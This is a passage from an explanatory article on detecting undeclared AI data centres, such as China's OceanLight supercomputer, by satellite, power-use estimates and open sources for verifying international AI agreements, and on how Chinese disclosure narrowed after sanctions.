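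*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assigns much of the search to national intelligence agencies. It rates both ordinary and infrared satellite imaging as highly feasible within a year. Infrared images can help because a busy data centre stays at nearly the same temperature all day. But the paper warns that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, and may not always distinguish data centres from factories.

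*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives the most specific estimate, concluding that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are "still mostly detectable", mainly by satellite. It gives no single probability, and finds that the search becomes intractable as the size threshold falls, partly because there are so many candidates. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, counting only those publicly labelled as data centres.

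How easily satellites can spot a site depends on its power use, not its computing speed. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, OceanLight's reported 35 megawatts would power about 23,000 H100s, but its AI capacity is equivalent to only 6,100. Its cooling plant would therefore be easier to spot than its capacity suggests, and an analyst who assumed the building held H100s would overestimate that capacity almost fourfold. Pilz and colleagues found that energy efficiency improves by about a third each year, so newer machines with the same capacity need less power and are harder to find.

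Some proposals would require detection far below this level. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an agreement under which states would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. OceanLight has almost 400 times that much. Finding clusters equivalent to between 16 and 10,000 H100s would depend mostly on chip records, informants and inspections.

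The optimistic view depends on combining independent methods, which *How to Catch a GPU* says raises the chance of detection. If two such methods each had a 70 per cent chance of finding a site, at least one would succeed 91 per cent of the time. But papers, tenders and company announcements are not independent, because a single government order could stop all of them. Satellite images are a better complement, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent layer for this reason.

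An undeclared computer can also be hard to identify after its building has been found. Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell who uses a data centre even after a thorough analysis. At a military site, the owner would be obvious but the contents would not, and the state could refuse entry, as South Korea did. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would install special hardware in the data centres, so it would work only at sites the inspecting side already knew about.

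Governments may know more than the public. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that Washington secretly has a credible estimate of China's capacity, but argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its chips unless sellers have to identify their customers. Public researchers therefore cannot say how well intelligence agencies would do. A very large AI site would probably attract attention during construction, but a computer of OceanLight's size might well go unnoticed, or might pass for an ordinary data centre.

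### When the sources close

Pilz and colleagues write that China probably began releasing less information because announcements of its supercomputers around 2020 often led to American sanctions. The clearest change was that China stopped submitting machines to the Top500. The researchers also found fewer Chinese machines to add to their dataset in 2021 and 2022, but the number had risen again by 2024, and they estimate that their coverage of China never dropped below 10 per cent.

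Scientific papers remained a more useful source than the rankings. The Wuxi centre's scientists published their OceanLight results after the US government blacklisted the centre, and kept publishing after the stricter chip controls of October 2022. Some later papers were vaguer, including one that gave only lower limits for the processor in LineShine's pilot system, but nobody has shown that sanctions were the reason.

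In spring 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off some foreign subscribers from dissertations, conference papers, patents and official statistics. The Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies based on Chinese open sources had prompted Beijing's restrictions. The restrictions had little effect on what outsiders knew about OceanLight, because most of the important papers were in English and appeared at international conferences. They could matter more for a machine described only in a Chinese dissertation or a local journal.

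Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese machines, along with details that would identify the machines, because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had been redacted or replaced with malware. Researchers can ask them for the method, but ordinary readers cannot check which Chinese computers are in the dataset or where the figures came from.
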